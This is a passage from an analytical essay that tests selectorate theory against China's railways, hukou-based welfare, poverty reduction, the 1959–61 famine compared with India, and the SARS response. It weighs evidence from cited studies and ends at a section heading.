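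An official's rank, as well as his birthplace, seems to affect where China builds railways. Xiao Ma's *Localized Bargaining* (2022) describes how local governments competed for high-speed lines and stations, and finds that those whose leaders also sat on a higher-level party committee bargained more successfully. Such a station rewards a powerful official, but everyone in his city can use it, so it is best described as a club good for the city.

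### How one railway can be both

Liu Zhijun's career shows that the same project can provide both public and private goods. As railways minister from 2003 to 2011, he drove the construction of the high-speed network, which passengers still use. The railway contracts he helped a businesswoman win were private goods. In 2013 a court gave him a suspended death sentence for abusing his power and taking 64.6 million yuan in bribes, some of it from her.

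Suppose a line costs 100 billion yuan, including 10 billion in excess profits for firms close to senior officials. The excess profits are a private good, and the line is largely a public one. Counting the whole 100 billion as private spending, as the Tanzanian study would, overstates the reward to insiders tenfold, while counting it all as public spending leaves the reward out.

This example is also a problem for the theory, because a leader who only wanted to enrich his supporters could give them the 10 billion directly and save the other 90 billion. He might build the line anyway because the project disguises the payment, or because he can borrow the money and leave the debt to his successors. He might also expect the line to increase tax revenue, but in that case graft alone does not explain why he built it.

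China's costs also do not suggest that overpaying contractors was the main purpose. According to the World Bank, high-speed lines cost $17 million to $21 million per kilometre in China, about two-thirds of the cost in other countries. Low wages, standard designs and cheap rural land all lowered costs, so there may still have been room for substantial graft. But for the network as a whole, the private share was probably modest. Premise 3 holds reasonably well for railways and expressways under the theory's definition of a public good, though not under the economist's.

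### What registration decides

Premise 3 is weaker for schools, clinics and pensions, because access to them depends on a person's hukou, or household registration. The state has used this system since 1958 to tie each person to a place. Until reforms that began in 2014, it also classified everyone as agricultural or non-agricultural. Children usually inherit their parents' registration. People can now work almost anywhere, but moving to a city does not give them a local hukou. Many of the largest cities grant one only to applicants with enough education, savings or years of insurance contributions.

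The number of people affected depends on the definition. The National Bureau of Statistics of China's *Communiqué of the 1% National Population Sample Survey in 2025* (2026) estimates that 480 million people had lived away from their registered town or district for more than six months. Of these, 122 million had moved only within the same city, which leaves a "floating population" of 358 million. The most relevant figure is narrower and comes from *People's Daily* (2026), which reports that more than 250 million people live in towns and cities long-term without local registration, including 170 million rural migrants and their family members. The 250 million make up more than one in six people in China.

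Schooling is often what matters most to these families. Cities have traditionally planned school places for registered children and asked migrants for proof of work, housing and insurance. Peng (2026), writing for a state news site, reports that officially 97% of migrant children of compulsory school age now attend public schools or have government-funded places in private ones. But the figure leaves out children whose parents did not bring them to the city, often because they could not get them into a school there. In 2020 about 67 million children lived apart from one or both parents because of migration. Access also narrows after age 15, since many cities restrict migrants' entry to academic high schools, and pupils generally have to take the university entrance exam in their home province unless they meet strict conditions.

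Health insurance depends on both registration and employment. Public insurance covered 34% of the population in 2004 and 91% by 2010, according to Huang (2014), in *Social Protection under Authoritarianism*, but benefits varied by scheme and region. In 2010 the scheme for urban employees paid on average 68% of a patient's hospital costs, and the scheme for other urban residents paid 55%. The rural scheme was even less generous. Spending per person on urban insurance was more than four times as high in Beijing as in Jiangxi, a poorer inland province.

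The government has since merged the two less generous schemes, but the gap between employees and everyone else remains. A migrant without a formal job usually joins his home county's scheme, which pays less for treatment elsewhere. Pensions are even more unequal, as approximate national averages for 2023 show.

| Group | Monthly pension | Share of eligible hospital costs that insurance pays |
|---|---|---|
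| Retired officials and other state employees | 6,000 yuan | 85%, plus a supplement for civil servants |
| Retired company employees | 3,000 yuan | 85% |
| Rural residents and townspeople without formal jobs | 220 yuan | 68% |

A retired official thus receives a pension about 27 times as large as a retired farmer's. Part of the difference reflects contributions, since employees and their employers pay in a share of wages every month, while most farmers pay a few hundred yuan a year. But until 2014, Chinese officials paid no contributions. Civil servants in many democracies also have better pensions than the average citizen, but a gap this large is extreme.

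### Reform up to 2026

Beijing has tried to loosen the system for more than a decade. In 2016 it introduced residence permits that entitle migrants to some local services, and in 2019 it told cities with fewer than three million people to stop restricting registration. Permit holders can now use about three-quarters of the basic services on the official list. *People's Daily* describes how the reforms affected a woman from Yichun who works in Nanchang, the capital of the same province. In 2021 she had to return to Yichun for subsidised antenatal care, but during her second pregnancy in 2025 she received it in Nanchang on the same terms as local women.

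In May 2026 the State Council (2026) told local governments to gradually remove the remaining links between household registration and basic services. Caixin's *China's Cities Need Classrooms for Every Migrant Child* (2026) calls this the first national document devoted to providing services where people live. Cities that lack public school places must pay for places in private schools, and migrants with stable jobs and homes should become eligible for public rental housing.

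The guideline gives cities most of the responsibility but leaves them considerable freedom. They may take their finances into account and, for a time, ration services with points for years of work or residence. In July a deputy minister of public security said that each city would continue to adjust its own registration rules, the state news site China.com.cn (2026) reported. Zhang (2026), in *Will reluctance from local government undermine reforms to China's hukou system?*, raises the worry that a city that admits more migrants to its schools has to pay for them just as its income from land is falling.

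Points systems also favour people who stay in one place. Bonet (2026), in *'Hukou,' the invisible border that follows China's internal migrants*, interviewed a 37-year-old woman from Jiangxi who had just left a restaurant job in Zhengzhou after a brief spell at the city's iPhone factory. Since she was 16, she had worked in construction, electronics and hospitality in several provinces. Someone like her might contribute to the economies of several cities for decades without collecting many points in any of them.

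### Do graded benefits fit the theory?

The system appears to fit selectorate theory, since people closer to the party-state receive more. Huang argues that the leadership deliberately gives privileged benefits to elites and broad but modest ones to the masses. *The Strategic Balance between the Public and Allies* (Liu 2020) adds that when the Chinese state expands public welfare, it compensates its allies with new privileges.

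The basic model, though, has only two kinds of good, so it cannot represent several levels of benefit. In the Tanzanian study, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith add a third type, partly public and partly private, for people who matter to the leader but are not in his inner circle. Officials' pensions could be an example. But the better schools and hospitals of Beijing and Shanghai serve millions of people who have no part in choosing the leader, and calling them all members of an outer circle would leave the theory with few predictions to test.

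Hukou also has a simpler explanation. The government created the modern system to control movement into cities while it took cheap grain from the countryside to feed industrial workers. Later, cities kept migrants out of local schools because the cities had to fund those schools themselves. Neither reason depends on how many people the leader needs to satisfy, although both reflect how little power farmers had.

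The lowest grade is the hardest for the theory to explain. About 170 million people draw the 220-yuan pension, and hardly any of them can be coalition members, who have far better pensions. Because it goes almost entirely to outsiders, it is neither a private good for the coalition nor a public good that the coalition shares, and a leader who cares only about keeping his coalition loyal should not pay for it at all. The pension's small size fits the theory better than its existence does. It costs about 460 billion yuan a year, or less than 0.4% of GDP, while China invests nearly eight times as much in transport.

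## How much of China's poverty reduction was the state's doing?

The fall in poverty is the best-known evidence for premise 4, that the state provided China's public goods itself and in unusual amounts. But a government can reduce poverty by supplying things such as schools or cash, by permitting people to farm, trade and move, or by abandoning a policy that kept them poor. Permitting markets and abandoning bad policies require little of a leader, so the decline is a problem for selectorate theory mainly to the extent that it came from supplying things.

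### What the 800 million figure counts

*Four Decades of Poverty Reduction in China* (2022) reports that the number of Chinese people living on less than $1.90 a day fell by close to 800 million in four decades. The World Bank wrote it with the Development Research Center of the State Council, a government think tank, so the Chinese state co-wrote this assessment of its own record. The poverty rate fell from 88% in 1981 to 0.3% in 2018, which works out to a drop of closer to 870 million people. Counting from 1990 gives about 750 million.

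The choice of poverty line matters even more. In June 2025 the World Bank adopted its current line of $3.00 a day, in 2021 prices. China has its own line for rural areas and has raised it twice, in 2008 and 2011. The 2011 line is called the 2010 standard because it is set in 2010 prices.

| Poverty line | Starting year | Poor at the start | Approximate fall in the number of poor by 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
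| World Bank, $3.00 a day (current) | 1990 | More than 80% of the population | More than 900 million |
| World Bank, $1.90 a day (earlier) | 1981 | 88% of the population | 870 million |
| World Bank, $1.90 a day (earlier) | 1990 | 66% of the population | 750 million |
| China, 2010 standard | 1978 | 97.5% of rural people | 770 million |
| China, 2010 standard | 1990 | 73.5% of rural people | 660 million |
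| China, 1978 standard | 1978 | 31% of rural people | 250 million |

China's first poverty line, used when the reforms began, was worth only about $0.98 a day in 2011 prices. By that standard, two-thirds of the 770 million people the government now says it lifted out of poverty were not poor.

Chen and Ravallion (2020), in *Reconciling the Conflicting Narratives on Poverty in China*, explain why some measures show little or no progress. With a poverty line that rises as the country grows richer, roughly as the official lines did, poverty fell only from 24% in 1985 to 16% in 2013. With a line set at a constant share of average income, poverty rose because inequality rose. Both measures partly track inequality, so a fixed line is better for judging whether poor people could buy more than before. By every fixed line in the table, hundreds of millions of them could.

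### From collective farms to factory wages

Under Mao, villagers worked in collectives that paid them with little regard for effort and sold grain to the state at low prices. In late 1978, some villagers in Anhui, a poor inland province, divided their collective's land among households, at first in secret. Each household owed a quota and could keep or sell the rest of its harvest. By the end of 1983, 94% of rural households farmed under such contracts. Economists attribute 30% to 50% of the growth in farm output from 1978 to 1984 to this change.

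The prices the state paid for crops also rose more than fivefold between 1978 and 1995, while the prices of industrial goods in the countryside rose less than threefold. Farmers could therefore buy nearly twice as many of these goods with the same harvest.

Ravallion and Chen's *China's (Uneven) Progress against Poverty* (2007) divides the fall in national poverty into the decline within the countryside, the decline within cities and the effect of people moving between them. About 75% of the fall between 1980 and 2002 came from the countryside and 20% to 24% from movement to cities. Montalvo and Ravallion's *The Pattern of Growth and Poverty Reduction in China* (2010) compares provinces where farming, industry and services grew at different rates. It also finds that farming was the main driver of poverty reduction in the 1980s and 1990s.

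Lugo, Niu and Yemtsov (2021), in *Rural Poverty Reduction and Economic Transformation in China*, followed the sources of household income for longer, using surveys from 1988 to 2018. They wrote income per person as

(adults ÷ household members) × (farm + industrial + service earnings + transfers + property income, all per adult).

They then took two surveys, replaced one component at a time with its value in the later survey, and recalculated how many people fell below the official 2010 poverty line. Because the result depends on which component changes first, they averaged the results over every possible order. The method shows which incomes rose, but not why.

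Rural poverty in these surveys fell from 61% in 1988 to 40% in 1995, mainly because farmers earned about 8% more each year. Between 1995 and 2002, farm earnings contributed nothing to the decline. Labour income accounted for half of it, with industry and services contributing about equally. Much of this work was in small rural firms, known as township and village enterprises, whose workforce had grown from 28 million in 1978 to 123 million by 1992. Local governments owned many of these firms, so they can't be neatly classed as either state or market. After China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001, export industries employed many more villagers, and by 2007 rural poverty had fallen to 14%.

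Smaller families helped reduce poverty throughout. Having fewer children per adult accounted for 7 of the 22 percentage points by which poverty fell between 1988 and 1995. The state was partly responsible for this, but through restricting births rather than providing goods or services. Fertility had already fallen from 6.4 births per woman in 1965 to 2.9 in 1978, before the one-child policy.

Lugo and colleagues found that each percentage point of economic growth reduced poverty less in China than in Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan, South Africa and Vietnam. If China's rulers had been unusually devoted to the poor, it should have reduced poverty by an unusually large amount. What was unusual about China was how fast its economy grew and for how long. Rising inequality slowed the decline in poverty until about 2010.

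### Repairing earlier damage

Some of that growth only made up for lost time. In *Poverty in China since 1950*, Ravallion (2021) asked how poor China would have been in 1980 if it had followed the path of South Korea and Taiwan. Both also began the 1950s poor and mostly rural, and both had interventionist governments, but they kept family farms and built export industries, while Mao collectivised farming and put heavy industry first.

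Ravallion used a low poverty line, roughly $0.90 a day in 2011 prices. By that measure, poverty in South Korea and Taiwan together fell from 73.3% in 1950 to 0.3% in 1980. Had China's rate fallen by the same 73 points from its 1950 level of 87.5%, it would have been 14.5% in 1980 instead of 41.6%. That 27-point gap is about two-thirds of the poverty that Deng inherited, or some 270 million people. Nearly all of the gap arose before 1970, in the decades of collectivisation and the Great Leap famine.

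The comparison assumes that poverty would otherwise have fallen in parallel. Ravallion tested this assumption by repeating the calculation for earlier periods, back to 1820, and found an average "effect" of only one point before the Communists took power. The estimated damage rose to 37 points when the calculation allowed for household consumption tending to grow more slowly than GDP.

South Korea and Taiwan, however, had advantages that Mao's China lacked. In 1950, 55% of South Koreans and 29% of Taiwanese aged 15 to 64 had finished primary school, compared with 7% of mainland Chinese. Both places then received large amounts of American aid and could sell to American consumers, which a Communist China could hardly have expected. The true figure may therefore be lower than two-thirds, but it would have to be far lower for the repair of earlier mistakes to be only a minor cause of the fall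 in poverty.

China took until about 1990 to make up the lost ground if poverty is measured by the $0.90 line, and until 2003 if it is measured by a line of $1.40. A leader who stops forcing farmers into collectives helps them enormously without having to divert much money from his supporters.

Mao's government kept villagers' incomes low, but it also gave them the schooling and health that later helped them to earn more. The World Bank and the Development Research Center stress that by 1978 primary enrolment had reached 96%, which was as unusual for such a poor country as its long life expectancy. Collectivisation had also left land evenly distributed, so almost every rural family had a plot to farm when the collectives broke up.

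### Did the reforms make basic needs dearer?

Sullivan, Moatsos and Hickel (2023), in *Capitalist reforms and extreme poverty in China*, reject the usual account of these decades. They argue that a poverty line set in dollars misses how cheap necessities were before the government lifted price controls. They estimate how many people could not afford a basket with 2,100 calories a day, some protein, fat and vitamins, clothing, heating and three square metres of housing. By this measure, poverty averaged 5.6% between 1981 and 1990, compared with 51% in India. It then rose to 68% in 1995 as the basket's cost went from $0.35 to $2.70 a day, and fell back to roughly 5% by 2018.

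Moatsos had earlier doubted the low figures for the 1980s. Official prices mean little if shops have nothing to sell, and he had estimated non-food prices as a mark-up on food prices because he had no direct data on them. When he instead used the non-food costs implied by 1995 prices, he got a poverty rate of around 100% before the reforms of the 1990s. He settled on a rough guess of 60% for the 1980s.

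In the 2023 article, he and his co-authors reply that the state had also kept rent, coal and cloth cheap, so the 1995 prices do not apply to earlier years. They add that China did well on other measures of welfare. In 1981, 45 of every thousand Chinese babies died before their first birthday, compared with 74 in Brazil, 83 in Indonesia and 112 in India. This is good evidence that the $1.90 line exaggerates how poor China was compared with those countries.

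The poverty estimates by Sullivan and colleagues do not convincingly show that the reforms impoverished most of China in the 1990s. The researchers checked their rates against health and schooling in 1981 and 1990, but not in 1995, when their estimate peaks at two-thirds of the population. If that many people had really been unable to afford subsistence, death rates should have jumped, yet infant mortality kept falling. Their index of the cost of necessities also covers only urban prices, but most Chinese people still lived in the countryside, where families grew much of their own food and gained from higher crop prices. Cheap grain in the cities had come partly at these farmers' expense. The reforms probably did hurt many city workers who lost subsidies and secure jobs.

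### The campaign of 2013 to 2020

By 2013 growth had become much less effective at reducing the poverty that remained. About 82 million rural people were still below the official line, many of them in remote mountain areas or too old or ill to work. Xi made ending their poverty by 2020 a test of his rule. Bikales (2021) describes in *Reflections on Poverty Reduction in China* how ending rural poverty increasingly replaced GDP per person as the main criterion for the "moderately prosperous society" that the party had promised for decades.

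Earlier programmes had directed money to poor counties and villages, where better-off households often gained most. The new campaign began with a register of poor households. The central government estimated how many poor people each province had and divided the total into quotas for every lower level of government. About 800,000 officials then went to the villages to identify poor households. Few villages had reliable income records, so the officials also looked at housing and belongings. They missed some poor families and listed others that did not need help, and the government had to order several rounds of checks.

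Each registered household received a plan, which could include a job, a small loan, a repaired house, cash or help with medical bills. To leave the register, a household needed an income above the poverty line and adequate food, clothing, housing, schooling, basic health care and safe water. Where land was too poor or remote, the government moved whole communities, about 9.6 million people in all, to new housing, often close to towns.

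The campaign also set targets for 832 poor counties, each of which had to meet the standard. Party secretaries from the provinces down to the villages answered for the results, which their superiors and outside evaluators checked every year. By early 2020, government bodies and state firms had sent 2.9 million cadres, organised into 255,000 teams, to work in poor villages. Rich coastal districts also had to help poor inland partners. Mawei in Fujian, for example, supplied Yuanzhou in Ningxia with money, doctors, teachers and factory jobs. In the first eleven months of 2020, 3,000 Yuanzhou residents went to work in Fujian, almost half of them from registered poor households.

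In February 2021 the government declared victory in its campaign against poverty. Over eight years it had spent almost 1.6 trillion yuan from dedicated anti-poverty funds, or about 16,000 yuan for each of the roughly 99 million people who left poverty after 2012. The eight-year total is less than half of what China invests in transport in a single year. Including loans and help from richer provinces, the campaign may have cost up to 1% of GDP in 2020.

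Whether it was good value is unclear. The World Bank and the Development Research Center acknowledge that the data needed for a proper evaluation aren't available. The best study they cite, by Samuel Freije-Rodriguez and Fuchang Zhao, compared provinces from 2010 to 2017 and found that a 10% increase in anti-poverty funds per poor person lowered the poverty rate by only 0.16% to 0.77%. Earlier county programmes may have done better. Lingsheng Meng compared counties just above and below the cut-off for help between 1994 and 2000, and estimated that the programme raised rural incomes by about 38%.

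Transfers reached the poorest households. Among the poorest fifth of rural people, public transfers rose from 10% of income in 2013 to 20% in 2018. Lugo and colleagues attribute almost half of the fall in poverty in those years to transfers, mainly public ones, and most of the rest to a drop in the number of children.

There is less evidence on how well the gains have lasted. Beijing kept support in place for another five years and told local officials to watch for households at risk of falling back into poverty. According to official figures, average rural income in the former poor counties rose from about 14,000 yuan in 2021 to about 17,500 in 2024. But an average can rise while some families become poor again, and officials who reported such cases would be reporting their own failures. The five years ended only in 2025, so it is too early to know how many households can manage with less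 help.

### How much was public goods provision?

By a rough calculation, direct aid accounts for only a little over a tenth of China's official poverty reduction. Without public transfers, rural poverty in 2013 would have been about 12.7% instead of 8.4%, a difference of some 40 million people. If transfers also explain half of the exits from poverty since then, they account for about 80 million of the 770 million people in the official total. This slightly overstates what the state gave, because some of the transfers were pensions that recipients had paid into.

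Schools, clinics, irrigation, better seeds and roads must have contributed more, by raising what people could earn. No decomposition isolates their effect, because it shows up in the surveys as higher farm income or wages. But the break-up of the collectives alone explains up to half of the early growth in farm output, and higher crop prices and freedom to take other work explain much of what followed. Public goods that the state had to pay for probably account for well under half of the fall in poverty.

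Premise 4 is therefore only partly true of China's poverty reduction. A defender of selectorate theory could even call the freedom to farm and trade a public good, since it reached nearly everyone. It cost the state very little, and the theory allows rulers with small coalitions to provide cheap public goods. The defender would still have to explain why Mao withheld that freedom for two decades.

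The targeted campaign accounts for much less of the decline in poverty, but it is harder to reconcile with selectorate theory. It sought out the poorest residents of remote villages, who had no part in keeping Xi in power. Some of its money went to builders and local firms, and successful officials could hope for promotion, but Xi could have rewarded these groups without seeking out the poor.

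## Famine, information and the comparison with India

The famine of 1959 to 1961, when the party sent cadres to take villagers' grain, killed more people than any other on record. It followed the Great Leap Forward, a campaign Mao launched in 1958 to raise farm and industrial output quickly. Meng, Qian and Yared (2015), in *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961*, cite estimates of 16.5 million deaths (the demographer Ansley Coale), 30 million (Judith Banister), which is nearly 5% of the population, and 45 million (the historian Frank Dikötter). The estimates vary so widely because officials recorded deaths badly, and each estimate depends on how many deaths went unrecorded and how many people would have died anyway.

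### From false harvests to empty kitchens

By 1958 the state controlled almost all of China's food. Villagers farmed collectively and ate in communal kitchens. They could not legally store grain or move away, so a family had no other source of food when the kitchen ran out.

The false harvest reports grew out of an earlier purge. In 1957 Mao invited criticism of the party and then punished the critics, branding nearly half a million people "rightists". Many were local officials, and criticising grain policy was a common offence. He and Wu (2025), in *The Shadow Cost of State Violence*, describe how the officials who remained competed to report miraculous harvests. National figures overstated grain output by 88% in 1958 and 59% in 1959.

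These reports raised the amount of grain villages had to hand over, because the state claimed 80% to 90% of anything above their assessed needs. Between 1957 and 1959, the amount it took rose by 40% while output fell by 13%, so its share of the harvest rose by about 60%. When villages could not deliver, officials accused farmers of hiding grain, ransacked their homes and withheld their rations.

In July 1959 the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, raised the danger of famine at a party meeting in Lushan. He is the only top leader known to have done so. Mao denounced him, removed him from his post and began another purge, which reached millions of party members. The government ignored Peng's warning when it procured grain that autumn, and deaths peaked the following spring.

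China also kept exporting grain to pay for industrial equipment. Exports in the late 1950s were only about 2% of output, but by the calorie figures in Meng and colleagues, 2% of the 1959 harvest would have kept about 40 million people barely alive for a year, or fed 17 million properly. The government did not respond systematically until the summer of 1960. In 1961 it ended the famine by sending grain to the countryside, running down 30 million tonnes of reserves and importing more than it exported.

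Selectorate theory explains part of the famine well. The victims were overwhelmingly villagers outside the coalition, while city rations rarely fell below subsistence. But a leader who cares about revenue should not want to starve the people who produce it. The 1960 harvest fell again, partly because farmers were too weak to work and had eaten their seed.

The loyalty norm may help explain the mistake. In the model, a leader can pay supporters less when they are easy to replace, and he always knows how much revenue he has. In 1959 Mao did not know how much he had, because officials who feared for their posts had good reason not to tell him. A strong loyalty norm can therefore leave a leader less informed, an effect the basic model leaves out.

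### Why fertile regions suffered most

Meng and colleagues found that the famine was more severe in places with better harvests. They calculated that the 1959 harvest left the countryside with 2,329 calories per person per day after procurement, almost three times the 804 they considered necessary for survival. If that is even roughly right, the famine depended on how the state divided the food between places.

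They then compared 19 provinces that accounted for about 87% of the famine deaths. Because harvest figures had been falsified, they estimated output from weather, soil, land area and rural population, based on how these related to output in years outside the Leap. Normally, a province's death rate was unrelated to how much grain it grew per person. During the famine, provinces that grew more per person had higher death rates, and an increase of one standard deviation in output went with a rise of about half a standard deviation in mortality.

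Death records could be false too, so the researchers used the 1990 census to repeat the test in 511 counties. Where famine was severe, fewer babies were born and fewer young children survived, which left unusually few people of the affected ages three decades later. This shortfall was larger in counties with better farming conditions, even within the same province.

Their explanation is that planners set quotas in advance, based on harvests from two or more years earlier, and took a larger share from fertile regions. In their example, two farming regions and a city each need 100 tonnes of food. Harvests fall 20% below normal one year in five, and the planners set quotas to give all three places about the same expected amount.

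| | Fertile region | Poorer region | City |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal harvest | 250 | 170 | 0 |
| Fixed quota | Gives up 106 | Gives up 29 | Receives 134 |
| Food left in a normal year | 144 | 141 | 134 |
| Harvest in a bad year | 200 | 136 | 0 |
| Food left in a bad year | 94 | 107 | 134 |

Even the bad harvest totals 336 tonnes, more than the 300 needed to feed everyone. The fertile region still goes hungry because it has the largest harvest and so loses the most grain, while its quota does not fall.

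Meng and colleagues estimate that this mechanism accounts for 32% to 43% of the famine deaths. It could have operated even if local officials had reported harvests honestly, although exaggerated reports would have made its effects worse. This weakens the common explanation that inflated harvest reports caused nearly all the deaths, but more than half of the deaths would still be due to other causes.

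### Ambition and fear

Officials' career incentives may be one of those causes. *The Tragedy of the Nomenklatura* (Kung and Chen 2011) compares provinces run by full members of the Central Committee with those run by alternates. Full members had little left to gain, because it was very hard to enter Mao's Politburo without a record in the revolution (Farley 2011, *Displays of Loyalty*), while alternates could still hope for full membership. Kung and Chen found that excess procurement was about 3% higher under alternates, which was associated with 1.11 more deaths per thousand people. Political rank alone explained about 17% of the excess death rate.

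These numbers now deserve little confidence. In a 2023 *Expression of Concern*, the American Political Science Review warned that misreported models and wrongly calculated indicators may make the core findings unreliable, and the original data are unavailable. Kung's *The Emperor Strikes Back* (2014) used a different design, comparing officials ranked just above and just below the line between full and alternate membership. The procurement gap at that line was three times the average gap. This supports the idea that ambition mattered, but Kung was one of the original researchers.

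The evidence on fear is better. In 1,389 counties, He and Wu compared the number of people purged in 1957 with what happened during the Leap. They counted a county as over-extracted if procurement left less than 165 kilograms of grain per person for the year. An increase from 55 to 226 purge victims raised the chance of over-extraction by 11 percentage points and the annual famine death rate from about 26 to 28 per thousand. Before the Leap, heavily and lightly purged counties had followed similar trends. He and Wu also used two earlier campaigns of repression as a check, since neither concerned grain policy. The effect on deaths is modest, but it captures only differences between counties, so the purge's full effect was larger if it frightened officials everywhere.

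### Sen's case for elections and a free press

The economist Amartya Sen made the best-known argument that famine depends on political institutions. In *Democracy as a Universal Value*, Sen (1999) maintains that no substantial famine has ever occurred in an independent democracy with a relatively free press. He reasons that famines are easy to prevent, but rulers never starve in them and so need some other reason to act. Elections and opposition parties provide one by making failure politically damaging, while newspapers expose the problem in time. He argues that disastrous policies continued in China for three years because nobody could challenge them.

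The claim that prevention is easy holds up well. Daniel (2005), who criticises Sen's slogan but not his analysis, gives a rough calculation in *Sen on famines and democracy*. A famine usually threatens at most the poorest tenth of a population, whose consumption may be about 3% of GDP, so restoring what they have lost might cost 1.5% of GDP. China, with its reserves and exports, could clearly have afforded this, but a very poor state may not be able to prevent famine alone. Rubin (2008), in *The Malawi 2002 Famine*, found that Malawi had plural institutions, a free press and a government that took food security seriously, and he blames the famine on the country's worsening relations with the foreign donors it depended on.

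Elections do not always give governments a reason to relieve famine. Plümper and Neumayer (2007), in *Famine Mortality, Rational Political Inactivity, and International Food Aid*, point out that relief costs other citizens money, through taxes or higher food prices, so a government may lose more votes by helping a hungry minority than by ignoring it. They connect this to selectorate theory by noting that an autocrat can protect only the affected members of the elite, while a democratic leader usually needs measures that reach everyone in danger. Their data on 130 developing countries from 1972 to 2000 support their prediction that famine deaths are possible in democracies but likely to be fewer than in autocracies.

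Their main example is the Indian state of Bihar, where drought struck in 1966. The central government at first refused to accept how serious the crisis was, and the state government would not declare a famine before an election. The next state government declared one in April 1967. Most of the grain that eventually arrived was American aid. Official death rates imply about 50,000 extra deaths in 1966 and 175,000 in 1967, although the records are poor. *Democracy, News Media, and Famine Prevention* (Myhrvold-Hanssen 2003) cites a survey which found that daily intake in several areas fell from 2,200 calories per person to nearly 1,200. Sen and his co-author Jean Drèze had listed Bihar among the famines that India averted, but Drèze later wrote that there was little evidence for the boast that nobody had starved.

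A free press can help even without democracy. Myhrvold-Hanssen credits Nigeria's newspapers with drawing aid to the drought-stricken north in 1973 and 1974, when the army ruled the country. Sudan had competitive elections and a free press from 1986 to 1989, yet its south suffered a severe famine. The press largely ignored southerners, who had too few seats in parliament. Mao conceded in 1962 that "without democracy you have no understanding of what is happening down below". But Peng had told the leadership what was happening, and his warning did not help. In China the lack of pressure on leaders mattered at least as much as the lack of information.

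Sen's defenders can answer most of these cases. Sen speaks only of substantial famines, and he excludes those in Ireland and British India because foreigners governed both. Others add that he means functioning democracies, which rules out countries like Sudan. Such qualifications can make the claim true by definition, since any democracy that has a famine can then be dismissed as functioning badly. Daniel notes that Sen even listed Zimbabwe under Robert Mugabe as a functioning democracy. Autocracies can also avoid famine, as Kenya did for decades and China has since 1961.

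The more modest claim that democracy makes a very large famine much less likely still holds. Even if hunger caused every extra death in Bihar, the toll was under 0.5% of the state's population, about a tenth of the proportion that died in China.

### India's ordinary deaths

In *Hunger and Public Action* (1989), Drèze and Sen compared ordinary death rates in the two countries, which were about 12 per thousand in India and 7 in China. For India's 1986 population of 781 million, the difference amounted to 3.9 million extra deaths a year. Every eight years, these extra deaths equaled the toll of China's entire famine. Drèze and Sen did not conclude that India had served its poor better than China.

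United Nations estimates of life expectancy show both halves of the comparison.

| Year | China | India |
|---|---|---|
| 1950 | 44 | 42 |
| 1960 | 33 | 45 |
| 1970 | 57 | 48 |
| 1980 | 64 | 54 |
| 1990 | 68 | 59 |
| 2000 | 72 | 63 |
| 2010 | 76 | 67 |
| 2023 | 78 | 72 |

China's life expectancy fell far below India's during the famine but was well above it a decade later. The gap was about ten years in 1980, when both countries were very poor, and is about six years now that China is much richer.

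Sen's argument helps explain why India did worse than China in ordinary years. A famine is sudden and visible, so newspapers report it and voters blame the government. Chronic hunger changes little from day to day and rarely makes news. Myhrvold-Hanssen observes that it is also much harder to end than a famine, because ending it takes far more than a relief programme.

Democracy did not make India's high mortality unavoidable. The southern state of Kerala had the same elections and free press as other Indian states, but its life expectancy in 1981 was 67.6 years for women and 63.5 for men, compared with about 52 for both in India as a whole. Kerala was one of the poorer states, but it had land reform and much higher literacy. It roughly matched China's life expectancy without a famine.

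### Averages and disasters

A government can provide well for people in ordinary years and protect them badly from disaster, or the reverse. Selectorate theorists usually test their claims on averages such as life expectancy or school enrolment. China's coalition score did not change between 1960 and 1980, yet on those measures China in 1980 is evidence against the theory, while China in 1960, during the famine, seems to fit its predictions closely.

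How Mao ran the Leap gives some support to the idea that his real coalition was smaller than Deng's. Meng and colleagues report that about seven men on the Standing Committee made nearly all decisions on procurement, and that Mao cut their meetings from twice a week to six a year. But the later gains in life expectancy do not follow the size of the coalition. Much of the rise came before Mao's death in 1976, helped by mass health campaigns, and it continued through the Cultural Revolution, when he had turned on much of the party leadership.

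Selectorate theory may explain the risk of disaster better than it explains average outcomes. China lowered ordinary mortality despite its small coalition, but the small coalition meant that almost nobody could force Mao to change course once he was wrong. If that is the main effect of coalition size, it will appear in how often disasters happen and how long they last, and it will mostly not show up in comparisons of averages.

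## Epidemic control from SARS to the end of zero-COVID

China has faced two dangerous new coronaviruses since 2002, when it was already far richer and better informed than in 1959. Controlling an epidemic takes early warning, containment and, if containment cannot last, an orderly exit from the restrictions. All three protect almost everyone, and a leader can hardly reserve them for his supporters, since a virus that spreads among villagers eventually reaches ministers. China did badly at early warning both times. It then contained COVID better than almost any other country, but handled the exit from its zero-COVID policy badly.

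### SARS

SARS, a severe pneumonia, appeared in the southern province of Guangdong in November 2002, and health workers had noticed it by mid-December. Yanzhong Huang, a scholar of Chinese health policy, reconstructs what followed in a chapter of the Institute of Medicine's *Learning from SARS* (2004). Experts finished a report on the disease on 27 January and marked it top secret. For three days, nobody authorized to open it was available. Under Chinese law, any infectious disease was a state secret until the Ministry of Health announced it, so a doctor who warned the public risked prosecution.

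Under pressure from text messages about a "deadly flu", provincial officials held a press conference on 11 February and reported 305 cases. Propaganda officials halted coverage again later that month, shortly before the national legislature's annual session. By March the disease was spreading in Beijing. The city government hid its extent from both the public and the party leadership, and military hospitals withheld their figures from the health ministry. On 2 April, Premier Wen Jiabao chaired a meeting that declared SARS under control.

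A week later, *Time* magazine reported that Jiang Yanyong, a retired military surgeon, had accused the health minister of lying. The World Health Organization (WHO) had already advised travellers to avoid Guangdong and Hong Kong. On 17 April the Politburo Standing Committee ordered accurate reporting, and three days later the health minister and the mayor of Beijing lost their posts. By the end of May, the party-state had disciplined nearly 1,000 officials.

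Local officials, who had been secretive about the outbreak, then became zealous about containing it. They sealed off villages and university campuses, set up temperature checks on roads and quarantined 18,000 people in Beijing. The government offered free treatment. By mid-August China had no known cases, after more than 5,300 infections and 349 deaths. It also helped that people with SARS mostly infected others after falling ill, so isolating the sick stopped most of the spread.

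In his chapter, Huang attributes the slow start of the SARS response partly to the division of power among top leaders. The Standing Committee had just grown to nine members and the former leader Jiang Zemin still commanded the military, so more people had to agree before the government could act. If so, a slightly larger coalition made the response worse. But Xi had far fewer equals to consult in 2020, and the warning was late again.

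### A system to prevent a repeat

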